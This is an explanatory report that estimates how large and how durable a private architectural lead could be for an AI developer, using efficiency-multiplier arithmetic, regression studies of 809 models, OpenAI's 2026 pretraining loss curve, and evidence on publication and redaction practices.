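# Whether a secret architectural breakthrough could give one AI developer a durable lead

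## What a private architectural lead is and how to measure it

Modern AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. A network's architecture is its design, meaning which operations it performs and how information flows between them. A developer that finds a much better architecture and keeps it private has an architectural lead. It can train a stronger model than its rivals can with the same resources, until they acquire the same idea or an equivalent one.

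The standard example of an architectural advance is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many earlier language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and keep a running memory of it. A transformer compares all the words of a passage with one another at once, through an operation called attention. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The rest of the industry built on the published design. A private architectural lead is roughly the advantage Google would have had if it had kept the design secret.

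Besides an architecture, a model requires data (the text, code and images the network learns from), compute (the arithmetic operations spent on training) and a training method (the procedure that adjusts the network a little after each batch of examples). Training produces the weights, billions of numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. Two models with the same architecture can have entirely different weights.

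*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The term covers architectures, training methods and ways of cleaning data, but not weights, raw datasets or hardware. Much of the evidence about secrecy and leads concerns algorithmic insights as a whole rather than architecture specifically.

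### Why a better architecture acts like extra compute

Developers often compare designs by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for one quarter. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens (the words or word fragments into which the model divides text), and lower is better.

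Loss falls as a developer uses more training compute, with diminishing returns. A better architecture reaches any given loss with less compute. The efficiency multiplier, written G here, is how many times more compute a rival would need to reach the same loss without the new method. If G is 10, a training run of 10²⁵ operations reaches the same loss as an ordinary run of 10²⁶. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes it as a way of converting algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute.

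The conversion is useful, but it handles two kinds of improvement badly. The first is a design that makes larger amounts of compute usable. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that this has probably been the main contribution of better model designs, because older designs become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. Past the point where the old design breaks, a rival still using it cannot match the leader with any amount of compute, so G has no finite value. The second is a design that only helps after training, such as multi-query attention, a variant of the transformer that saves memory when a finished model is running. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts its training gain at about 1x, meaning no gain. A company that had kept it secret would have had a cheaper product but no lead by this measure.

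### Size and durability

Saying that a company is "a year ahead" can describe either the size of its lead or its durability. The size is how long rivals would need, at the current pace of progress, to get where the company is today. The durability is how long the company will stay ahead before rivals have the same advantage or an equivalent one.

The size of a lead and its durability can vary independently. A developer with a tenfold multiplier that leaks after three months has a large lead that ends once rivals have put the method to work. Another developer with a twofold improvement that nobody else ever finds stays slightly ahead for years. G and the pace of the field determine the size of the lead, while its durability depends on secrecy, staff, what outsiders can learn from the model, and how hard others are looking for the same method.

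Size can be derived. Suppose the leader and a follower have equal training compute, and everyone's effective compute grows by a factor F each year. On the day the leader starts using its method, it has G times the follower's effective compute. After *t* years the follower's has grown by F^t. The follower reaches the leader's starting level when

F^t = G, so t = ln G / ln F.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put annual growth at about threefold from algorithms and about fivefold from training compute, so F is 15 and ln F is about 2.71. A multiplier of 3 then puts the leader 1.10 / 2.71 = 0.41 years ahead, or about five months. A multiplier of 10 gives about ten months and a multiplier of 100 about twenty. Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the multiplier, a hundredfold improvement, which would be an extraordinary find, gives only twice the lead of a tenfold one.

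The leader also grows at rate F during those months, so when the follower reaches the leader's old position, the leader is as far ahead as before. In this formula, a follower that never gets the method trails by the same interval indefinitely. But the leader is the only one with any particular capability for a limited time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from the observation that once someone has demonstrated a capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Even with perfect secrecy, then, a tenfold architecture would give its owner about ten months alone with each new capability.

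### How much depends on the pace of the field

The estimated lead depends on F, which is uncertain. The threefold figure for algorithms comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval alone, the lead from a tenfold multiplier ranges from about eight to thirteen months. Epoch AI's newer *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, a 16- to 60-fold improvement per year. It looks only at the most compute-efficient model to reach each capability level, and it counts later training stages as well as pretraining.

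The size of the lead in months, for different assumptions about yearly growth:

| Growth from algorithms | Growth from compute | F | G = 3 | G = 10 | G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | none | 3 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 3x (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | 5x | 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6x (Epoch AI) | 5x | 30 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 16x (MIRI, low end) | 5x | 80 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 60x (MIRI, high end) | 5x | 300 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

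The bottom two rows probably understate the lead over a follower with no access to the leader's work, because catch-up rates already reflect some leakage. Developers catching up to a known capability can read the leader's papers and train on its outputs. The top row shows how much followers rely on hardware growth to catch up. If compute stopped growing, the same secret would give a lead two and a half times as long.

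F is not constant either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is one company's loss on a test set from its own code, and it does not translate directly into F. But if the whole field has sped up, every lead has become shorter in months. Doubling ln F, by raising F from 15 to 225, halves every entry in that row, even though the leader's models are still better by the same amount. A five-month lead in a fast year may therefore represent as much progress as a ten-month lead in a slow one.

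### When the assumptions fail

Equal compute is the assumption that most obviously doesn't match the industry. If the leader has *r* times the follower's compute, the lead becomes ln(rG) / ln F. With G = 10 and F = 15, as before, the lead is ten months at equal compute. It grows to fifteen months if the follower has a third of the leader's compute and shrinks to about five if the follower has three times the leader's compute. If the follower has ten times the leader's compute, the lead is zero.

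Such imbalances are realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta also held large stocks. The ratios change over time too. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares Anthropic's growth with 3x for OpenAI. If training compute follows spending, that difference shifts the gap between the two companies by a little over a month each year, even if neither has a new idea.

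The formula also assumes that G is the same at every scale, which was not true of the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces G with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For the step from LSTMs to transformers, the paper reports a multiplier of 7.9 at a small scale and, by extrapolation, about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. At F = 15, those multipliers give leads of nine months and nineteen months. The lead from an architecture of this kind widens as compute budgets grow. A developer testing it on small models could therefore badly underestimate the gain, and a thief with few chips would benefit little from stealing it.

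A leader that combines its secret with everything the rest of the field discovers may not keep the full benefit of both, though this is often implicitly assumed. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one by one, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7x. If later public methods provide some of the same gain as the secret one, G shrinks even if the secret never leaks.

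### Measuring a lead from outside

A leader can estimate its own G by training models with and without the new method. Outsiders have much less evidence. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that laboratories rarely share such data.

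Even these curves do not show an architectural lead. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that different training data and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, produce different scores, so one company's loss is hard to compare with another's. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. By his reading of OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all of the company's progress came from elsewhere. Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, because without it a falling loss could come from either a better design or a bigger run.

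Companies also guard that figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train its Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. Even when METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The public can usually see that a company is ahead, but it is much harder to tell whether an architecture is the reason.

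### What kind of secret an architecture is

How long a private lead lasts depends first on the kind of secret behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: its complexity, how many people need access to it, the medium it is stored in (documents, code, weights or someone's memory), and its observability, or whether outsiders can detect it from the system's behaviour. They add two that affect its value to whoever takes it: transferability, or how easily it carries over to other models and hardware, and shelf life, or how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or another party discovers it.

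An architecture can do badly on nearly all of these for its owner. The core idea may fit into a few lines of pseudocode or a short conversation. The engineers who write the training code need to know it, and so may those who run the finished model. It is in their heads as well as in the code, and outsiders may be able to infer part of it from benchmark results or the model's outputs and response times. It is also useful to anyone who trains models of the same general kind.

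A weight file is nearly the reverse. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system with 671 billion parameters, it runs to hundreds of gigabytes, which nobody can memorise or mention at a party, and a company can hold it on a few secured servers. A thief who does get it has a working model at once. But the file is one model, and it ages as newer ones appear, whereas an architecture can improve every model its new owner goes on to train. That owner still needs the chips, data and engineers to train them. (The file can also give away some of the methods behind it, so the two secrets are not fully separate.)

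A complete training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code, so it is far harder to steal than an idea, and many of its tricks don't show in the model's behaviour. Much of it may also be useless elsewhere, because engineers fitted it to one company's chips and data. A leader whose advantage lay in such a pipeline would have better natural protection than one with a single brilliant design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. They give the transformer's attention mechanism as an example of a transformative idea that could leak through an overheard phone call.

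A leader can lose its advantage in six ways:

- by publication, when the company or its researchers describe the method openly;
- by theft, when an intruder or an insider takes code, documents or weights;
- by staff movement, when people who know the method go to work for a rival;
- by inference from behaviour, when outsiders work out the design from what the model does and how fast it does it;
- by distillation, when a follower trains its own model on the leader's outputs and picks up some of the abilities without learning the architecture;
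- by independent rediscovery, when another group finds the same method, or an equivalent one, for itself.

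## How large an advantage better methods have given

Putting a multiplier of 10 or 100 into a formula is easier than telling whether any developer has had one. MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the most direct attempt to find out in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, looking for companies whose models score higher than their training compute would predict.

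Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, then fitted this equation:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(y / (1 − y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect measures how much better or worse a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute at the same time. The residual is the part specific to one model.

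Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the logit, so an effect of size *d* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*d*/0.79). The period effect for the last months of the sample is 0.69, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 7.5. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 makes it 2.3 times as efficient as a small developer. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 makes it about 61 times as efficient, the largest difference between developers. Models from the same company also vary a great deal. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

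### Differences at the frontier

A 61-fold advantage would amount to a lead of about eighteen months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Microsoft and Nvidia had the highest figures, but neither led the industry in this period. Their advantage appears mainly in small models that perform well for their size.

At the frontier, compute mattered much more. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance to compute and 88% of the second's. The logit of the score rose by 2.5 between the two models. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the residual subtracted 1.3. The researchers conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

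That conclusion doesn't quite follow for a private lead. The 80 to 90% figure explains why frontier models score well in absolute terms. Two companies with equal compute could each owe 88% of their performance to compute, and the whole gap between them would still come from methods. A private lead is therefore better measured by the difference between developer effects, which between OpenAI and Meta corresponds to a multiplier of 2.2, or three to four months.

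The same conversion gives OpenAI's multiplier over other rivals, for the full sample and for a separate regression on the 61 largest models from major developers. A multiplier below 1 means the rival got more out of its compute.

| Rival | All 809 models | 61 large models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| xAI | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Google | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Microsoft | 0.2 | 3.3 |
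| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1.5 | 24 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 31 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are within a factor of three of one another in both columns, which is equivalent to five months at most. The second column also shows larger gaps, such as Meta's 31x, which would be equivalent to about fifteen months. So a well-run laboratory may have had a very large advantage in methods over a weaker one, but there is no sign that it had one over its closest competitors.

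None of these numbers is very reliable on its own. Microsoft goes from five times as efficient as OpenAI to less than a third as efficient when the sample changes. Nvidia is the most efficient developer in the full sample but comes last among large models by a factor of more than 10,000, and differences in methods are unlikely to explain a gap that large. In the full sample, the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically distinguishable from zero. xAI's good result also conflicts with the view of a commenter on MIRI's catch-up estimate, who wrote that xAI's Grok 3 is widely believed to have made up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute. The commenter said the same of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which does fit the table.

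### Why a developer effect is not an architecture

The developer effect covers everything a company does consistently better than others, so architecture is only one of many possible sources. Mertens and colleagues mention fine-tuning, good datasets, engineering skill and "teacher" models, which are larger models whose outputs help to train smaller ones.

Training on the output of larger models could by itself account for some of the most impressive figures. The smallest model from a major developer to reach a score of 15% is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 10²¹·⁴ operations, a fiftieth of what the first model to reach that score needed. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left with the larger model as its teacher. A compute figure that low can hardly include training the teacher. Microsoft's best-known small models, the Phi series, learned heavily from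 text that larger models had written, so a similar omission probably inflates Microsoft's multiplier too.

The spread within companies also suggests that much of the variation in efficiency has little to do with architecture. A developer's models from the same period tend to share most of their design, yet their efficiency varies 41-fold. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the spread within companies is 186-fold, and the researchers suspect that some developers were targeting mathematics specifically.

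The method could also miss a real architectural breakthrough, because it gives each company one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If a company had switched to a much better secret design in late 2024, part of the gain would have ended up in the residuals of its later models, along with luck and fine-tuning. Poor training data could also hide the gain from a good architecture. The study is good evidence that companies differ in efficiency, but it can't measure how much any of them gained from its architecture.

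### What if the compute estimates are wrong?

Kaplan, writing from inside an AI laboratory in December 2026, gives a very different account. He says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. The second claim matters for the regression because Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for the leading proprietary models.

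The effect of such errors depends on their pattern. If outsiders overestimate the compute of every Anthropic model by the same factor *k*, the error goes entirely into the estimated developer effect. The coefficient on compute doesn't change, and Anthropic's multiplier comes out *k* times too low. Anthropic's multiplier in the full sample is about 9 relative to small developers, so if its compute were consistently overestimated tenfold, the true multiplier would be about 90. This bias makes secret methods harder to detect, and it is worst for the companies most likely to have them.

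An error in the data for a single model mostly affects that model's residual, and this may have happened with GPT-4.5. The dataset puts its training compute at 10²⁷·⁶ operations, about 40 times the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. The regression also makes it look surprisingly inefficient, with a residual 1.3 lower than Llama 2 70B's, which amounts to a 44-fold loss of efficiency. OpenAI may have trained an inefficient model, but overestimating its compute about fortyfold would produce nearly the same result.

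If GPT-4.5 used only 10²⁶ operations, compute would account for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise at the frontier, or two thirds, instead of more than all of it. This estimate keeps the coefficient at 0.79, which is reasonable because most of the 809 models are open ones with published sizes. Even with this fairly extreme correction, compute is still the largest single factor.

The regression stops in March 2025, while Kaplan's claim extends to a later period in which reinforcement learning played a much larger part. The regression also leaves out ten reasoning models, because the researchers had no figures for the compute that such models use while answering. With those models included, compute was still the biggest driver of frontier progress, but by a smaller margin.

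Better algorithms can be the main source of AI progress without giving any developer a lead. If every laboratory's methods improve sixfold in a year, none has pulled ahead. IT之家 reports Anthropic's McCandlish as saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their figures. This is weak evidence of a private lead, because the comparison is incomplete and outsiders can't check it.

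It is also somewhat unclear which models McCandlish meant. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays his clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it more impressive. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Those models would matter most for a lead at the frontier.

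### Gains that appear only at scale

All of these estimates treat a better method as a fixed multiplier on compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating the gains from individual innovations. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods raised training efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team retrained small models, removing key innovations from those years one at a time, and could account for less than a factor of 10. A survey of published results on other innovations added less than another factor of 10. Together these explained less than a 100-fold gain, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

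The team then trained models at a range of sizes and found that most innovations gave about the same multiplier at every scale. The main exception was the move from LSTMs to transformers, whose benefit grew with scale. By extrapolating that growth to large training runs, the researchers could account for about 6,930x of the original 22,000x, most of it from this one change of architecture.

A gain grows in this way when the new design's loss falls more steeply with compute. Suppose the old design's loss above some floor is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute, and the new design's is proportional to C^(−b), with *b* larger than *a*. Setting the two losses equal shows that the multiplier is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), which rises with compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented design that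 gives a gain of 1.1x at 10²⁰ operations and 4x at 10²⁵. If that gain grew steadily, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply it by about 1.3.

This has mixed effects on secrecy. A researcher who tried Davidson's hypothetical design at 10²⁰ operations would see a 10% improvement, which is easy to mistake for noise, and would probably drop the design. Universities and small companies couldn't confirm the full gain even if someone described the method to them. Only organisations able to spend a great deal on testing would be likely to discover the method or believe a rumour about it, so fewer people would be searching and a hint from outside would be less useful.

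But the rivals a leader worries about have large compute budgets and can run the test. They mainly lack a reason to spend the money on this design when there are dozens of others to try. A departing employee could give them that reason in one sentence, by telling them that the design works at scale.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme form of this dependence on compute. It replaces the usual effective-compute model with one in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. After a sudden leap in algorithms, capability rises only as far as the available compute allows, and the rest of the gain comes only with more chips. Real methods presumably fall somewhere between the two models. Gundlach and colleagues reach the related conclusion that algorithmic progress has helped builders with more compute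 more than it has helped smaller ones.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

The MIT study compares companies over several years, so it would blur a sudden jump inside one of them. The loss figures OpenAI released in November 2026 track one company's successive models and appear to show such a jump. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, date the start of the sevenfold acceleration to February 2026.

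According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, and says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. On METR's fitted line, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break in the trend, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

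Converting the 0.12 fall in loss into a multiplier on effective compute requires knowing how much the loss falls when compute rises tenfold and the methods stay the same, which OpenAI hasn't published. If each tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.05, the multiplier would be more than 200. If it lowered the loss by 0.1, the multiplier would be about 15. Either multiplier would include an unknown contribution from larger training runs.

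The size of the break is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz mentions several reasons for caution about the data. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

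OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so a token covers more text on average and is harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were. That would make the trend before 2026 look too flat and exaggerate the contrast with the fall after February, but it wouldn't explain the fall itself unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

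A more serious puzzle is that other measures show no matching break. METR found no change in trend at that point in two indexes that combine many capability tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index. In a 5 December research note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest a reason. Models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem, and improving that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill in some years and mostly from pretraining in others, while total capability rose fairly steadily.

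The hypothesis is tentative, but there is good evidence that pretraining loss and capability do not always improve together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A large fall in loss could also add less to a company's overall position than the loss curve suggests.

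Even if the fall in loss is real, it need not come from a discovery. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that publicly known events explain most of it. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it had a new model, code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. That gap left time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary improvements, and then scale up quickly with compute it hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

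The sharp break in OpenAI's loss curve seems most likely to show that OpenAI had been behind in pretraining and caught up, which would have given it little or no lead over Anthropic. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's progress. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that Anthropic's chart ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last with a markedly lower loss.

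If the jump did come from two years of modest improvements, a leak of any one would give away only a small part of the total. But a rival working normally during those two years would probably have found many of them already.

### What would count as a jump

Ordinary progress in methods is threefold a year by Ho and colleagues' estimate and sixfold by Epoch AI's. A threefold advantage is therefore at most a year's normal progress, and one good year of research could produce it without a breakthrough. A reasonable threshold for a discontinuity is two years of ordinary progress arriving at once, which is 9x at the lower rate and 36x at the higher. With compute also growing fivefold a year, a 9x gain would give a lead of roughly ten months and a 36x gain roughly thirteen.

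The multiplier should also measure the gap to the nearest capable rival at the scale of a frontier training run. Microsoft's 60x meets neither condition, because it compares mostly small models with those of small developers. OpenAI's improvement in 2026 may well have passed the threshold relative to its own earlier work, but nobody has shown that it passed it relative to Anthropic or Google.

The transformer qualifies because of its extrapolated 77-fold gain over the LSTM. It is the only clear case among architectures between 2012 and 2023, the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. One such discovery in eleven years suggests a roughly 10% chance each year that somebody finds another, and a lower chance for any particular company, but a single case is very little to base a rate on. Reasoning models might count as a second jump, though in training methods rather than architecture, and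 their gains are hard to express as a pretraining multiplier.

The rate may also change soon. According to overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's post, an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the prediction, and several laboratories might make such advances at the same time. On the evidence so far, a developer with unusually good methods should expect a multiplier of perhaps two to four over its closest rivals, worth about three to six months. A secret tenfold advance is possible but would be rare even for a leading laboratory.

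## What laboratories publish and what they withhold

Publication is the route a developer controls most. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Google researchers, described the transformer in full, and anyone with enough chips could build on it. OpenAI released its first GPT model, also a transformer, about a year later, and ChatGPT in 2022. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), 许 quotes the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, who calls Google's paper a classic cautionary tale because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays Google for it.

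Google did benefit from publishing the transformer. In 2021 researchers at Zhuiyi, a Chinese company, published rotary position embeddings, a better way to represent word order in a transformer, and Google's own Gemma models use them. A year later a Stanford-led team published FlashAttention, which computes attention while moving much less data to and from a chip's memory. If Google had kept the transformer secret, it would have had to make these improvements itself.

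Google also had little way of knowing in 2017 how valuable the transformer would become. "Attention Is All You Need" was mainly about translation, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so much of the architecture's value lay in training runs far larger than any at the time. A policy strict enough to hold back the transformer would also have held back many papers that turned out to be useless to competitors.

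### The turn to secrecy

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave extensive test results but withheld the architecture, model size, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recalls that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, expected everyone to see within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Other observers noted that the secrecy began when the models became commercially valuable. The two explanations are hard to separate because the methods most dangerous to spread are mostly profitable too.

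Paper counts show only a modest decline in industry publishing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen 14% since 2020. Both declines began before GPT-4.

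But a count of papers gives one on a new architecture the same weight as any other. The conference study finds that the remaining industry papers document their methods better than before, and suggests that many may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, companies have mainly stopped publishing the work that a rival would most want to read.

Start-ups publish especially little. 许 describes a study by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works. It covered 317 AI companies that were privately held and worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never had an employee as first or corresponding author of a paper. OpenAI received almost 40% of the citations in the dataset, yet only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more papers as first or corresponding author. The study leaves out blog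 posts and technical reports, where AI companies now put much of their research, so it understates how much they publish. It also leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are not start-ups.

Google DeepMind kept its academic habits longer. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made papers harder to publish to protect its edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The rules particularly affected work that could reveal valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

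A six-month publication delay is long enough to train a first model with a new method, since outsiders estimate that even the largest training runs take three to four months. The delay would be much less useful if Google wanted to keep a tenfold architectural improvement to itself for years. DeepMind would presumably use the review to block publication of a discovery that large.

### What developers disclose in 2026

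The leading American laboratories now disclose much more about their results than about their methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code each employee has contributed per quarter since 2021. It shows an eightfold increase for engineers by the second quarter of 2026, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's loss curve doesn't explain how the company improved its models. The test text is OpenAI's own code, as Cotra and Denain note, so rivals can't easily score their models on it.

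Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal almost the whole architecture when they release a model. Nobody can run the weights without knowing how many layers the network has, how its attention works and where each number belongs.

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, some of which explain their methods in far more detail than they need to. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) describes a compressed form of attention that saves memory, and a "mixture of experts" design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. It also explains how DeepSeek trained the model with low-precision arithmetic, and says training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* points out that most open models come without the data or source code that produced them. A rival that downloads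 one gets the design without the complete training pipeline, which is often harder to reproduce.

A company that releases the weights of its best model therefore can't have a private architectural lead in that model. Several American companies keep their flagship models closed and publish the weights of others, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. These open models could use an older design, so they are poor evidence of what the closed ones contain.

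A developer can withhold even more by not releasing the model at all, because outsiders then cannot study its behaviour or train on its outputs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear view on this, half expected laboratories to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected public release. Participants also said that the need to earn money, leaks of milestones by insiders, and a culture of boasting about capabilities work against secrecy. A company could still earn money by selling a weaker version and using the full one itself.

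### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic provides the clearest recent evidence of what a laboratory guards. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute spent in each domain, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

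METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could say when something had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

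METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 had gone differently. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions, which covered some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, did not affect the conclusions. The difference probably has more to do with the question evaluators were asking than with the companies. Evaluators can learn what a model can do by testing it, but to find out how quickly a company is improving its models, they need the company's research records, which competitors want.

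The chair of the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

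None of this proves that Anthropic has a secret architecture. A rival would learn from a breakdown of Anthropic's compute by domain which lines of research the company had found worth paying for, even though the breakdown wouldn't reveal a method.

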